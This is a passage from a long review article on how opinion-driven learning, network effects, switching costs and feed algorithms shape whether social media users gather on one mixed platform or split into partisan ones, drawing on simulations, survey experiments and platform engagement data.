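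Zhang proves that every swap that raises the two movers' combined satisfaction also reduces the number of pairs of black and white neighbours. The movers ignore the effect on the neighbours they leave or join, whose satisfaction may fall. Mistakes can disturb any pattern, but they are less likely to turn a segregated city into a mixed one than the reverse.

The same neglect of others appears in a model from physics. *Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2009) describes a city whose residents like a half-full block best and prefer a crowded block to an empty one. In an example with 36 blocks of 100 flats and half the flats occupied, everyone could have lived in a half-full block. Residents who moved only for their own benefit ended up packed into 20 blocks that were 90% full, with the rest empty. If a few people leave a half-full block by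 chance, it becomes less attractive to those who remain, so more of them leave and the block empties.

Grauwin and colleagues then made residents give some weight to how a move affects everyone else. The city settled in its best state when this weight exceeded a critical value. That value was one-third when residents disliked full blocks as much as empty ones, and rose towards 1 as they minded crowding less. They found the same change from segregated to mixed with two groups, each caring about the density of its own members.

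The satisfaction curves in both of these models match the platform model's reward for μ above 0.5, up to a constant and a change of scale. Each rises steeply to a peak at one-half and then falls more gently. So the dilemma was known before anyone applied it to platforms. Banisch and colleagues also write that earlier models did not have several stable outcomes at once, but Schelling's second neighbourhood example and Lynham and Neary's model of two platforms both did.

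The new result is a dominant mixed platform with small one-sided platforms around it, which users can reach by learning. The housing models probably lack this outcome because blocks have limited capacity. A platform has room for everyone, but no block can hold a whole city, so a mixed city needs many mixed blocks, and these are as fragile as two mixed platforms side by side.

This also changes how much intervention a mixed platform needs to stay mixed. Törnberg compares keeping an online community diverse to balancing a stick on one's palm, which takes constant correction. His simulated users gain nothing from meeting the other side, so each departure makes the next more likely. In the platform model with μ above 0.64, however, a dominant platform recovers from small disturbances without intervention, because minority users still get more there than they would in their own camp.

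### The missing measurement

Nobody has yet measured μ in real users, so we can't tell which of the four ranges an actual group of users is in. Housing researchers do have surveys of people's preferences. Zhang cites the 1982 General Social Survey, in which 61.6% of black respondents chose a half-black, half-white neighbourhood as their favourite. In 1990 fewer than 3% of black residents of Chicago lived in neighbourhoods that were 40% to 60% black. The gap fits a dilemma of this kind, but discrimination and differences in income could also produce it.

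Researchers could test whether μ is above or below 0.5 by checking whether people on the larger side of an online community post more or less often as it becomes more one-sided. In the model, a majority user's reward rises with the tilt if μ is below 0.5 and falls if μ is above 0.5. Minority users' behaviour would not help, because a given tilt lowers their reward by the same amount whatever μ is. Even a clear result would not distinguish μ = 0.6, where a mixed platform is barely viable, from μ = 0.8, where it is the only stable outcome. For that, researchers would also have to estimate β and separate the effect of opinion from everything else that changes when a community loses its minority, such as its size and tone.

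## Why one platform can win: network effects and competing networks

Most economic explanations of why one service dominates start with the network effect, which the learning model leaves out. This effect can gather everyone on one platform even if nobody values a mixture of opinions.

### A small example of tipping

Suppose 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing users choose between platforms A and B, and each user gets one point for every 20 people on their platform. If nothing else mattered, and A had 110 users and B had 90, A would be worth 5.5 points to each of its users and B only 4.5. Some of B's users would switch, the gap would widen, and soon all 200 would be on A, getting 10 points each. Economists call this tipping.

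The example can also include a benefit from like-minded company, worth b points when everyone on the platform agrees with the user, nothing when the platform is evenly split, and −b when everyone disagrees. With everybody on A, each user still gets 10 points. If b is 4 and ten left-wing users move to B, they get 4.5 points there, while the left-wing users who stayed get about 9.3, so the movers will want to return. If 48 move, they get 6.4 points each, slightly more than the left-wing users still on A, and the remaining 52 left-wing users do better by joining them.

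| Benefit of like-minded company (b) | Left-wing users who must move before the rest gain by following | Points for each user on one shared platform | Points for each user in separate camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 48 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| 8 | 14 | 10 | 13 |

When the groups separate, each user loses half the audience, or 5 points, so everyone would be better off apart once b is above 5. But a user gains by leaving first only when b reaches 10. Between 5 and 10, people who would prefer separate platforms are stuck together, the reverse of the dilemma in the learning model. At b = 4 they would prefer to share a platform, but if they have already separated, a user who switches alone gets about 1 point instead of 9.

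### What lets several platforms survive

The example assumes that everyone likes A and B equally well apart from who else uses them. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard model of two products in which people's tastes differ. In this model, the market has only one possible outcome, whatever the starting point, if the benefit of extra users is small compared with the spread of tastes.

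Suppose size is again worth up to 10 points, and tastes range evenly from 20 points in favour of A to 20 points in favour of B. If A starts with 60% of users, its lead is worth 2 points, which attracts only 55% of users. The lead keeps shrinking, and both platforms survive. If tastes range only from 8 points in favour of A to 8 points in favour of B, the same lead attracts 62.5%, and the lead keeps growing.

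Limited time can also stop one network from taking all the activity. In *Digital Ecology* (Kleineberg and Boguñá, 2014), identical networks compete for the attention of the same people, who can be active on several at once. Active users draw in their friends, but people have a fixed amount of time and give more of it to busier networks. A parameter σ sets how much more. At σ = 1, a network with twice the activity gets twice the attention, and at σ = 2 it gets four times as much.

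This favours the leader, but a network where most people are already active has few left to win over, so extra attention brings it less and less. The number of networks, n, that can last together depends on which force is stronger:

σ < L/n − 1

Here L is how strongly users attract each other to a network, as a multiple of the minimum a single network needs to survive. At L = 6, three networks can coexist if σ is below 1, and two can if it is below 2. Above 2, only one survives. Domination by one network is stable at every σ, so a rival eliminated by a rise in σ does not return when σ falls again. This hysteresis occurs even when users do not differ in opinion.

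### Two feeds competing for the same users

*Social media battle for attention* (Somazzi, Ferro and colleagues, 2023) adds opinions and recommenders but leaves out the benefit of being on a larger platform. In its model, 800 users divide their time between platforms. A user's opinion can be any number. Its sign shows which side the user is on, and its distance from zero shows how extreme the user is.

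At each step, some users post. Most users post rarely and a few post often. Each poster picks a platform with probability equal to the share of their time they spend there, and the post reaches a fixed number of that platform's readers. The recommender picks each reader with probability proportional to 1/d^β, where d is the distance between the poster's and the reader's opinions. The exponent β is the platform's homophily, which measures how much its recommender favours similar users. At β = 0 the recommender ignores opinions. At β = 2 a reader one unit away is four times as likely to see the post as a reader two units away.

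Opinions then move according to this equation:

rate of change of xᵢ = −xᵢ + sum over platforms of [K × sum of tanh(c × xⱼ)]

The inner sum covers every user j whose posts reach user i on that platform. Without contact, an opinion fades to zero. Each contact pushes it towards the other person's side, with a strength K that can differ between platforms. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, which limits the effect of any one contact. The parameter c stands for how controversial the topic is.

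| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| One platform, weak influence (K = 0.3), β = 0 | All opinions fade to neutral |
| One platform, strong influence (K = 3), β = 0 | Everybody radicalizes on the same side |
| One platform, strong influence (K = 3), β = 2 | Two opposed camps |
| Two platforms with fixed time shares, one of them without influence | Any of these three, depending on K and the time shares |
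| Two platforms with free choice, β = 2 and β = 1 | The most active users gather on the platform with β = 2, and the others use both |

When users divide their time between the platforms in fixed shares, opposed camps can persist even if users spend more than half their time on the neutral platform, as long as influence on the other platform is strong enough. The neutral platform has K = 0 in these runs, so users there don't influence each other. Time spent on it weakens the effect of the polarizing platform but doesn't bring people's opinions closer together. A platform where people heard moderate views might reduce polarization more.

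Under free choice, each user wants a certain share of their contacts, 20% in the main case, to be with people whose opinions are far from their own. Every 100 steps, users adjust their time on each platform to get closer to that target. They count contacts on all platforms together, so a user can find agreement on one and argument on another. In Banisch and colleagues' model, by contrast, users judge each platform separately.

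With two platforms at β = 2 and β = 1, average satisfaction was about 40% higher than on the best single platform, and opinions were no further apart. The most active tenth of users, who also held the most extreme views, spent almost all their time on the more homophilic platform. The rest spent about 30% of their time there, so they were less exposed to the extremists. When users wanted only 10% of their contacts to be with people whose opinions were distant from their own, strongly homophilic feeds satisfied them best, and polarization rose.

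The extremists of both sides choose the same service, but its feed keeps them apart, so the outcome is neither segregated nor a dominant mixed platform. The model cannot produce a single winner in the usual sense, because a post reaches the same number of readers on a large platform as on a small one. It does suggest that a recommender can connect like-minded users within a mixed platform, which would give users in the tipping example less reason to leave.

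### Staying on a platform without liking it

If people stay on a platform because of its size, its popularity is poor evidence that they are glad it exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured the difference between the two among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2025). In the summer of 2023, they surveyed 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users and gave each three choices about deactivating the app for four weeks.

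| Choice | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave while everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Leave when the study has also asked all other participating students at the university to leave for pay | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Have all participating students leave, including oneself | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These are averages. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because a computer would set the actual offer at random, and naming too high a price could only lose them an offer they would have liked. In the last choice, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred that everybody leave, even without being paid. The follow-up brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports why users who wished the app did not exist still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of such users on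 Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

The students may just have disliked technology companies or enjoyed the idea of a collective break. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps. Users of those apps wanted payment even if everybody would lose access.

Selection is a more serious problem, since only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed, so the averages probably overstate users' dislike. The mass deactivation also never took place, because the researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. Participants in the Instagram study had estimated the chance that it would happen at about 45%.

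In the middle row of the table, users still wanted nearly $40 to leave, even though the study was asking their fellow students to leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some enjoy being among the few with access, or use the apps more for information than for contact with friends. If so, a group that left together might soon drift back, because each member would gain by returning. In the tipping example, by contrast, a large enough group stays where it has moved.

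The students were deciding whether to quit an app, not choosing between rival ones, and politics played no part. But the lesson also applies to political platforms, where people on the left and right may both stay on a large service without liking each other's presence or even the service itself.

### Lost followers and second accounts

Switching costs, such as lost followers, favour the existing arrangement. They can keep a dissatisfied minority on a dominant mixed platform, or keep two camps apart once they have separated.

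The value of contacts varies by platform. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) used similar payment offers to survey 19,923 American users. On average, users valued a month of access to Facebook at $101, Instagram at $91, LinkedIn at $87 and X at $78. Their own connections accounted for 23.7% of the value on Facebook but only 8.1% on X, or about $24 and $6 a month. The average X user therefore loses little by leaving their contacts behind, though a journalist with 100,000 followers may lose a lot.

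Platforms can also increase the disadvantages of not joining. People without an account can't see comments on TikTok, as Bursztyn and colleagues point out, or full threads on X.

Switching platforms is easier when others switch too. In January 2025, just before a planned American ban on TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues asked 900 young TikTok users how much they would value another app if they alone gave up TikTok, and how much if the ban removed everyone. The share who would value Instagram more than before exceeded the share who would value it less by 14 percentage points if they alone left, and by 48 points under a ban. For Snapchat, which people use mainly to message friends, the difference was about zero if they alone left and 15 points under a ban.

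The tipping example assumes that everybody uses one platform at a time. Keeping accounts on several makes a new platform much easier to try, because nobody has to give up the old audience. Suppose that b is 4, and that a left-wing user can keep 8 of platform A's 10 points by checking it now and then, while posting to a few like-minded people on B. That user gets about 12 points and doesn't need to wait for 47 others.

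A study of academics on Twitter fits this account. In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) searched for the Bluesky accounts of 276,431 of them and found that 18% had opened one by December 2024. Only 18.6% of those had deleted their Twitter accounts by early 2025. One contact's move was usually enough to raise the chance that an academic would follow, whereas people would have waited for many of their contacts to go if the move had required coordination. A classifier trained on simulated migrations classified only 3.6% of moves as the result of repeated prompting by several contacts. Academics who found more of their old contacts on the first day also stayed longer, though this may be because keener users looked harder for them.

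When people use several platforms, small services are more likely to survive beside a large one, but users may still give a newcomer less of their attention. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) describes Twitter users who opened Mastodon accounts after Elon Musk bought Twitter. The study finds that they kept posting about a wide range of topics on Twitter, while their Mastodon posts were more about Mastodon's own network and the move itself.

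### Size or mixed company

A dominant mixed platform can therefore arise because people want a large audience, because they want to hear both sides, or through both motives together. Suppose Banisch and colleagues' reward included a bonus proportional to a platform's size, reaching 0.2 when everybody is on it. Leaving aside random choices, a balanced dominant platform could then last at any diversity weight above 0.4, instead of 0.5. Equal separate camps would be as stable as before, because moving to the other camp's platform would not bring a larger audience.

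When a platform grows and one side comes to outnumber the other, it stays attractive if people want a large platform, but becomes less attractive to both sides if they want a mix of opinions.

Departures would be a sharper test, because they can separate the two motives from a wish for approval. Take a platform with 60 left-wing and 40 right-wing posters, and ask how a left-wing user feels when 20 people leave:

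| What the user values | 20 left-wing posters leave | 20 right-wing posters leave |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Worse off | Worse off |
| Mixed company | Better off | Worse off |
| Approval | Worse off | Better off |

At a diversity weight of 0.7, for example, the left-wing user's reward rises from 0.62 to 0.70 in the first case and falls to 0.50 in the second. Researchers could look for these patterns in how often the remaining members post. They could also adapt the payment experiments to ask people how much they would need to be paid to leave if only their allies, or only their opponents, were leaving too.

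A Brazilian court order suspending X on 30 August 2024 created a natural experiment, because people elsewhere lost contact there with Brazilians of every opinion. Quelle and colleagues found that academics outside Brazil who followed four or more Brazilian colleagues were over 7% more likely to open a Bluesky account than those who followed none. This suggests that people follow their contacts regardless of how doing so affects the mix of opinions. But the ban also sent many Brazilians to Bluesky, so the result cannot separate the effect of losing contacts on X from that of gaining them on Bluesky.

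## Do platforms reward the views of their majority? Seven platforms compared

Banisch and colleagues' model describes real users only if posts earn more approval when they fit the views of most people on a platform, and people post more on platforms where they have earned more approval. There is decent evidence for the first premise. Researchers know a lot about how likes affect when people post, but much less about the second premise, that likes affect which platform people post on.

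### Eleven million links to the news

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, collected almost 11 million posts that linked to news sites, most of them from January 2024. The posts come from X, Bluesky, Mastodon, LinkedIn, Truth Social, Gab and GETTR, another service popular with the American right. GETTR and LinkedIn had few such posts, so the researchers added some from other months. They left out Facebook because its data rules did not let them collect individual users' posts.

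They scored whole news sites rather than single articles. For quality, they used a list that combines six sets of ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics into one score between 0 and 1 for each of 11,520 sites. The BBC and Reuters score about 1, Fox News about 0.5 and Infowars about 0. For political lean, they asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to rate each site from −5 (extremely favourable to liberals) to 5 (extremely favourable to conservatives), and checked its answers against established measures.

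The news people shared leaned right on Truth Social, Gab and GETTR, and left on Bluesky, Mastodon and LinkedIn. X belonged to neither group.

Engagement here means likes plus reshares. A well-known journalist gets more of both than a student, whatever they post, so Mosleh and colleagues compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts. Suppose one Bluesky user's average engagement is 6 on links to the *Guardian* and 4 on links to Fox News, while a more famous user's averages are 600 and 400. The comparison uses only the difference between each user's own two averages, which is about the same in proportion for both users.

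News earned more engagement on platforms where most news shared its political lean, whether conservative or liberal. These opposite effects cancelled out across the seven platforms combined, so lean had no overall effect on engagement. The correlation between a platform's average lean and the advantage of conservative links there was 0.78. With only seven platforms, a standard calculation puts the true figure between about 0.07 and 0.97, so the direction is much better established than the strength. The differences between platforms remained after adjustment for the quality of the sites. Di Martino and colleagues also find that engagement favoured a platform's prevailing side in election data from 2020 and 2024.

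On the right-leaning platforms, partisan sites did better than neutral ones, while on the left-leaning platforms, neutral sites did as well as partisan ones or better. The learning model has no neutral users, but a real person who mostly shares neutral news would apparently have less reason to leave a left-leaning platform than a right-leaning one.

### Posts are not people

These results fit the model's first premise, but they come from comparing different posts by the same user, whereas the premise is about minority users who always post the minority's opinion. Such users add almost nothing to the comparison, because someone who links only to conservative sites has no liberal links to compare them with.

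Most people on a left-leaning platform probably have left-leaning followers, who will ignore the odd link to a conservative site. But a conservative on the same platform may have gathered a few hundred conservative followers and do well with links that get little response for everyone else. Liberal news would still get more engagement on average. In the model, minority users can't rely on like-minded followers in this way.

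A link is also an imperfect sign of opinion, since people often share an article to mock it. Likes and reshares can't fall below zero, but the approval reward in the model can. The data can therefore show that a minority opinion gets fewer likes and reshares than a majority one, which is enough to make another platform look better. But the model's minority users go silent because posting their opinion feels worse than saying nothing, and the data can't show that.

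A single month of data also can't show whether a platform rewards conservative news because its users are conservative, or whether its users share conservative news because they have learned that it is rewarded. If both premises of the model are true, both happen at once.

### The audience and the recommender

On all seven platforms, by contrast, a user's links to low-quality news sites got more engagement than the same user's links to high-quality ones. The lowest-rated sites got roughly 7% more engagement than the highest-rated. Mosleh and colleagues attribute this mostly to low engagement with famous newspapers such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, rather than unusually high engagement with the worst sites. High-quality news still got more engagement in total, because people posted far more of it.

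The quality result hardly matters for the choice between platforms, because a bonus that is much the same everywhere gives nobody a reason to move. It is more useful as evidence about where engagement comes from. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by engagement, so a recommender can't be responsible for it there. In NYU Stern's *Echo Platforms*, a summary of the study, co-author Jennifer Allen concludes that the patterns are "human tendencies, not just technical ones".

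X was the only platform that showed how many people had viewed each post. Low-quality links also got more views, but this effect was only a fifth as large as the effect on engagement. Most of the difference therefore seems to arise when people decide whether to like or share a post they have seen. However, views and likes increase each other, because X shows a post to more people when it is doing well.

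It would be a mistake to carry these two findings straight over to political lean. Liberal news did better on Mastodon as well, as it did on the other left-leaning platforms, and this does suggest that an audience can reward its own side without help from a ranking algorithm. But the platforms differed in other ways at the time:

- X ranked posts by predicted engagement.
- Bluesky let users pick from feeds that other people had built with their own algorithms, as *PolitiSky24* (2025) describes. It was also still closed to the general public. According to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026), open registration began in February 2024, a month after the study's data, when Bluesky had three million users. It had 25.9 million by that December.
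- Mastodon relied on feeds in order of time. Even so, a reshare there (a "boost") carries a post to the sharer's followers, so popular posts still travel further.

Mosleh and colleagues do not describe the feeds of LinkedIn, Truth Social, Gab or GETTR. All the evidence from platforms without a central ranking therefore comes from left-leaning ones, and it remains unknown how much of the reward for conservative news on right-leaning platforms came from software.

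In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) trained language models to predict a post's likes and shares from its text alone, after adjusting for the author's follower count and the time of posting. The predictions correlated with actual engagement at 0.58 on Mastodon, 0.31 on X and 0.29 on Bluesky. Mastodon has no central recommender, so a post's wording can matter a great deal to its reception even without one.

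Likes went to much the same things on all three platforms, such as personal stories, respect and compassion. Shares did not. On X, once Törnberg had set aside posts with links, insults and attacks on people's identity helped a post to spread, and respect and nuance held it back. Bluesky users preferred to repost neutral, unemotional language. On Mastodon, reasoning and nuance helped. (Extreme abuse did not pay on X: the most successful 1% of posts were less toxic than the typical post.)

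Törnberg included posts on every subject and did not measure which political side they were on. But his findings suggest that users with the same politics could still separate, with a combative person and a careful one learning to prefer different platforms. He also can't say how much of the difference between platforms comes from the audience and how much from the feed. Measuring that requires changing the feed while keeping the audience the same, as the experiments on Facebook and X did.

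### Likes and the timing of posts

The best evidence that people learn from approval concerns how soon they post again. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, borrowed a theory about rats pressing levers for food. In their model, posting again quickly takes effort, and waiting means going without likes in the meantime. The net reward from a post is

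net reward = likes − C/τ − R × τ

where τ is the time since the last post, C is how much effort posting costs this person, and R is the rate of reward they have come to expect. The two costs together are smallest when τ = √(C/R), so if the expected reward quadruples, the best waiting time halves.

After each post, the user raises or lowers R by a fraction of the net reward. They also change how long they usually wait between posts. If they waited longer than last time and the result was disappointing, they tend to post sooner next time. Users in the platform model correct their expectations in much the same way.

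Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to over a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of them on Instagram and the rest on forums for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70% of Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Instagram users waited 18% less time between posts, or about eight hours less, when their expected reward was high. On the forums, the wait was 8% to 18% shorter.

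People might get more likes during periods when they are keen and post a lot anyway. To rule this out, an experiment controlled the number of likes that 176 people received while they posted memes for 25 minutes on a site that imitated social media. Participants got 0 to 9 likes per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. They took about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes, a modest effect that the likes clearly caused.

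*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that users learn from likes. It compared seven models of the time between posts, using data from 2,696 Twitter users who had volunteered their account names in online wellbeing surveys. The best models combined learning from likes with habit, meaning a tendency to keep up one's recent pace whatever the response, and fitted better than the model of Lindström and colleagues. Users tended to post again sooner after a post that did better than their recent ones. Frequent posters relied more on habit than occasional ones.

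The platform model does not include habit in this sense. If habit ties people to a platform as well as to a pace, the most active users would be the slowest to leave a platform where the majority had turned against them. Because they also write a large share of the posts, the platform's mix of opinions would shift more slowly than the model predicts. Turner and colleagues did not test this because they had data from only one platform.

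The learning account explains responses to disapproval least well. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) compared Reddit users who had received an award or a high score with similar users who had not, and found that the rewarded users went on to post more often. But *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) found that commenters in four news communities posted more after negative feedback than after positive. A hostile reception seems to make some people write more, as in the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues.

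Data on when people post also don't show whether they are using another platform. An Instagram user who has been getting few likes and waits another eight hours before posting again may be posting on a rival service or doing something else entirely.

### Choosing where to post

The closest test of that choice is *The Effects of Feedback on Human Behavior in Social Media* (Das and Lavoie, 2014), which followed 1,696 Reddit users through 174,783 posts and comments in 7,037 subreddits. In its model, each user has a score for every subreddit and picks one with a probability proportional to its score. The initial scores reflect the user's own interests and each subreddit's overall popularity. After each contribution to a subreddit, the old scores shrink a little, and the votes and replies the contribution received add to that subreddit's score. About a third of the reward goes back to the user's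 original interests, which keeps users from ending up in a single subreddit.

Das and Lavoie's method predicted a user's next subreddit better than any of the simpler methods they tried, including one based on the user's last 25 contributions and each subreddit's general popularity. Votes mattered more than replies, perhaps because a reply can be hostile. Users were also more likely to return to a subreddit after posting there, whatever the response. Das and Lavoie could not tell whether posting had changed users' preferences or they had already changed.

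They then used the learning rates they had estimated from real people to simulate 100 users and four communities, one of which started with a tenth of the activity. Left alone, that community shrank to about 4%. In other runs, nine extra users stayed there for 200 rounds and voted for every new comment. Sometimes the community never caught on, or it grew and then collapsed after the extra users left. In other cases it still had more than half of all activity 500 rounds later. This is a push from one stable state to another, of the kind that could bring separate camps back together in the model of Banisch and colleagues.

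If a subreddit counts as a platform, Das and Lavoie provide direct evidence that people move towards the platforms that reward them. But they did not study opinions. Someone who gets more votes in a forum about cats than in one about New York has not necessarily found people who agree with them. Changing subreddits is also easier than changing platforms, since the user keeps the same account.

No published study appears to have done the same for separate services by tracking the rewards the same people received on each and where they moved afterward. Some studies come close. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2024) tracked academics who joined Mastodon in late 2022 and matched 3,131 of them to their Twitter accounts. Those with more followers on Mastodon early on were less likely to stop posting there, while those with large Twitter followings were more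 likely to stop. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) also compares the same people's followers on the two services. Neither study examines whether the likes people received on each service predicted where they posted next.

Such a study could use people who post on both Twitter and Mastodon. *Straddling Two Platforms* found that 99% of about 2,000 sampled Twitter users who had joined Mastodon kept tweeting, so they were collecting likes on both services. Researchers would need each person's monthly likes and number of posts on each service, and some measure of their politics. The model predicts that, of two people with equal follower counts on both services, the one in the political minority on Twitter will shift their posts to Mastodon sooner.

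Rewards would be hard to compare across platforms because ten likes on a small one may please someone more than fifty on a large one. Lindström and colleagues found that Instagram users with many followers got less out of each additional like. A fair test would therefore have to estimate how much each person values a like on each platform, rather than just count likes.

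## What feed algorithms add: experiments on Facebook and X

Banisch and colleagues' model leaves out recommenders, which can affect people's choice of platform. A recommender can separate the groups inside one platform, which gives the minority less reason to leave. It can also favour one side, for example by showing everybody more right-wing posts. Left-wing users may then go elsewhere even if they make up half of the platform.

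The best evidence about separation comes from Facebook, and the best evidence about favouring one side comes from X.

### What each side saw on Facebook in 2020

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to study both services with 17 academics. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. About 231 million people in the US used Facebook each month then, so it is a good example of one dominant platform with members from both political sides.

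Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, sorted the posts people saw by the political leaning of their source, which Facebook's own software estimates. The median user got 50.4% of their posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Political content made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

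González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, used aggregated data on 208 million American users. They compared the political news that people could have seen, because a friend, page or group had posted it, with the news that the feed showed them and the news that they reacted to. Segregation between liberals and conservatives was already high in the news people could have seen, and it rose at each step. A large body of news had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no similar body of news on the left. The project's summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), adds that 97% of the widely posted political links that fact-checkers had rated false reached more conservatives than liberals.

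Researchers disagree about how much the ranking of posts contributed. The segregation index in the study runs from 0, when both groups see the same news, to 1, when no news reaches both. Its value depends on whether one counts websites or single articles. If a newspaper publishes two columns, one seen only by conservatives and the other only by liberals, the index is 0 when counting websites, because both groups see the same site, and 1 when counting articles.

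González-Bailón and colleagues found that segregation rose between what people could have seen and what the feed showed them when they counted websites, but not overall when they counted articles. In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing (2023) concludes that ranking did not increase segregation, since González-Bailón and colleagues had warned that counting websites understates it. In their reply, González-Bailón and Lazer point out that the overall figure hides opposite effects. Ranking made the audience for links from users and pages more segregated, and the audience for links from groups much less so.

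Neither side disputes that the separation was already large before the ranking began. People had chosen friends, pages and groups that mostly agreed with them, and the feed drew on what those sources posted. Opinion groups can therefore stay separated even when one platform dominates. An index like that of Banisch and colleagues, which is based only on who posts on which platform, would score Facebook as well mixed if its users were evenly divided in opinion, although a typical user saw more than three like-minded posts for every opposing one. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) cites evidence that separation is stronger on Facebook than on Reddit, where even users with extreme leanings encounter a more varied group of people.

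### Suggested friends and suggested posts

Facebook also suggests friends, pages and groups, so people did not choose all their contacts unaided. In a longer analysis, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing notes that the 2020 studies could not show what effect these suggestions had. Two simulations indicate what effect they might have.

In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) gave 100 users one of two opinions and a few contacts each. At each step, one user either copied a contact's opinion or swapped a contact for someone who agreed with them. When users could pick any like-minded person and swapped often, the network split into two large blocks. When they could pick only friends of friends, as friend suggestions encourage, it broke into many small one-sided groups, and more people ended up with no contacts at all.

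Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 users who each followed about 15 accounts and also saw ten recommended posts per round. Users moved towards opinions close to their own, and sometimes dropped an account they disagreed with to follow the author of a recommended post. When the algorithm recommended the posts closest to a user's opinion, like-minded clusters formed before opinions had moved far apart, and the eventual division was deeper. When it recommended posts from accounts with many shared contacts, opinions typically diverged first.

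In both simulations, the users of a single service become divided without anyone leaving it. The simulations rest on simple assumptions about how people change their minds, so they are better evidence that software can cause such a division than that it has done so on Facebook.

### A worked illustration: a feed that favours one's own side

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. It adds a simple recommender to the reward formula of Banisch and colleagues' model. Let h be the degree to which the feed shows people like-minded posts, from 0 (the feed ignores opinions) to 1 (people see only their own side). The mix of opinions that a user sees is then

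seen mix = (1 − h) × O × own opinion + h

This is +1 when every post agrees with the user, 0 when the split is even and −1 when every post disagrees. The reward formula uses this number in place of the platform's actual mix. On a balanced platform, O is 0 and the seen mix is simply h, so the reward is (1 − μ) × h + μ × (1 − h). On a platform with only the user's own side, the seen mix is 1 whatever the feed does, and the reward is 1 − μ. Subtracting one from the other gives

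advantage of the balanced platform = (1 − h) × (2μ − 1)

| Feed | Balanced platform, μ = 0.7 | Own side's platform, μ = 0.7 | Balanced platform, μ = 0.3 | Own side's platform, μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| h = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| h = 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For people who mostly want diversity (μ = 0.7), the feed at h = 0.5 cuts the advantage of the balanced platform from 0.4 to 0.2, because it shows them less diversity. For people who mostly want approval (μ = 0.3), it also cuts the incentive to leave from 0.4 to 0.2. At h = 1 nobody has a reason to prefer either platform, since both look the same to their users.

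Facebook's figures give a rough estimate of h. If its users divide evenly and posts from neutral sources count as 0, the median user's seen mix is 0.504 − 0.147, or about 0.36. This includes the effect of users' choice of friends as well as the ranking. At μ = 0.7, an h of 0.36 would reduce the balanced platform's advantage from 0.4 to about 0.26.

The feed also changes what happens when a platform tilts. Suppose 70% of posters are on one side and μ is 0.7. Without a feed, a minority user gets a reward of 0.30, the same as on their own side's platform. With h at 0.5, the feed halves the tilt and adds allies, so the mix they see goes from −0.4 to +0.3 and their reward rises to 0.58. A majority user's reward falls from 0.54 to 0.42 because they see fewer opponents. At μ = 0.3, the feed reduces the minority user's incentive to leave from 0.80 to 0.28. This fits Törnberg's suggestion that a feed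 that shows people more of their own side could hold a mixed platform together.

This analysis compares rewards but does not simulate the dynamics. For people who value diversity, the feed makes a mixed platform less attractive, but it also makes the platform's appeal less sensitive to a tilt toward one side. Only a simulation could show which effect is stronger. The formula also fails at the extremes, because at h = 0.5 it gives a lone dissenter an even mix of posts even though there are no allies to write them. It also uses the posts people see as a proxy for the reactions they get, and the two may differ on a real feed.

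### Changing the feed on Facebook

Nyhan and colleagues tested what happens when people see fewer posts from their own side. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers.

| Source of posts seen | Normal feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
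| No clear leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% |

By the same rough calculation, h fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Users reacted to fewer like-minded posts because they saw fewer, but they were more likely to react to each one they saw. They became slightly less likely to react to each post they saw from the other side.

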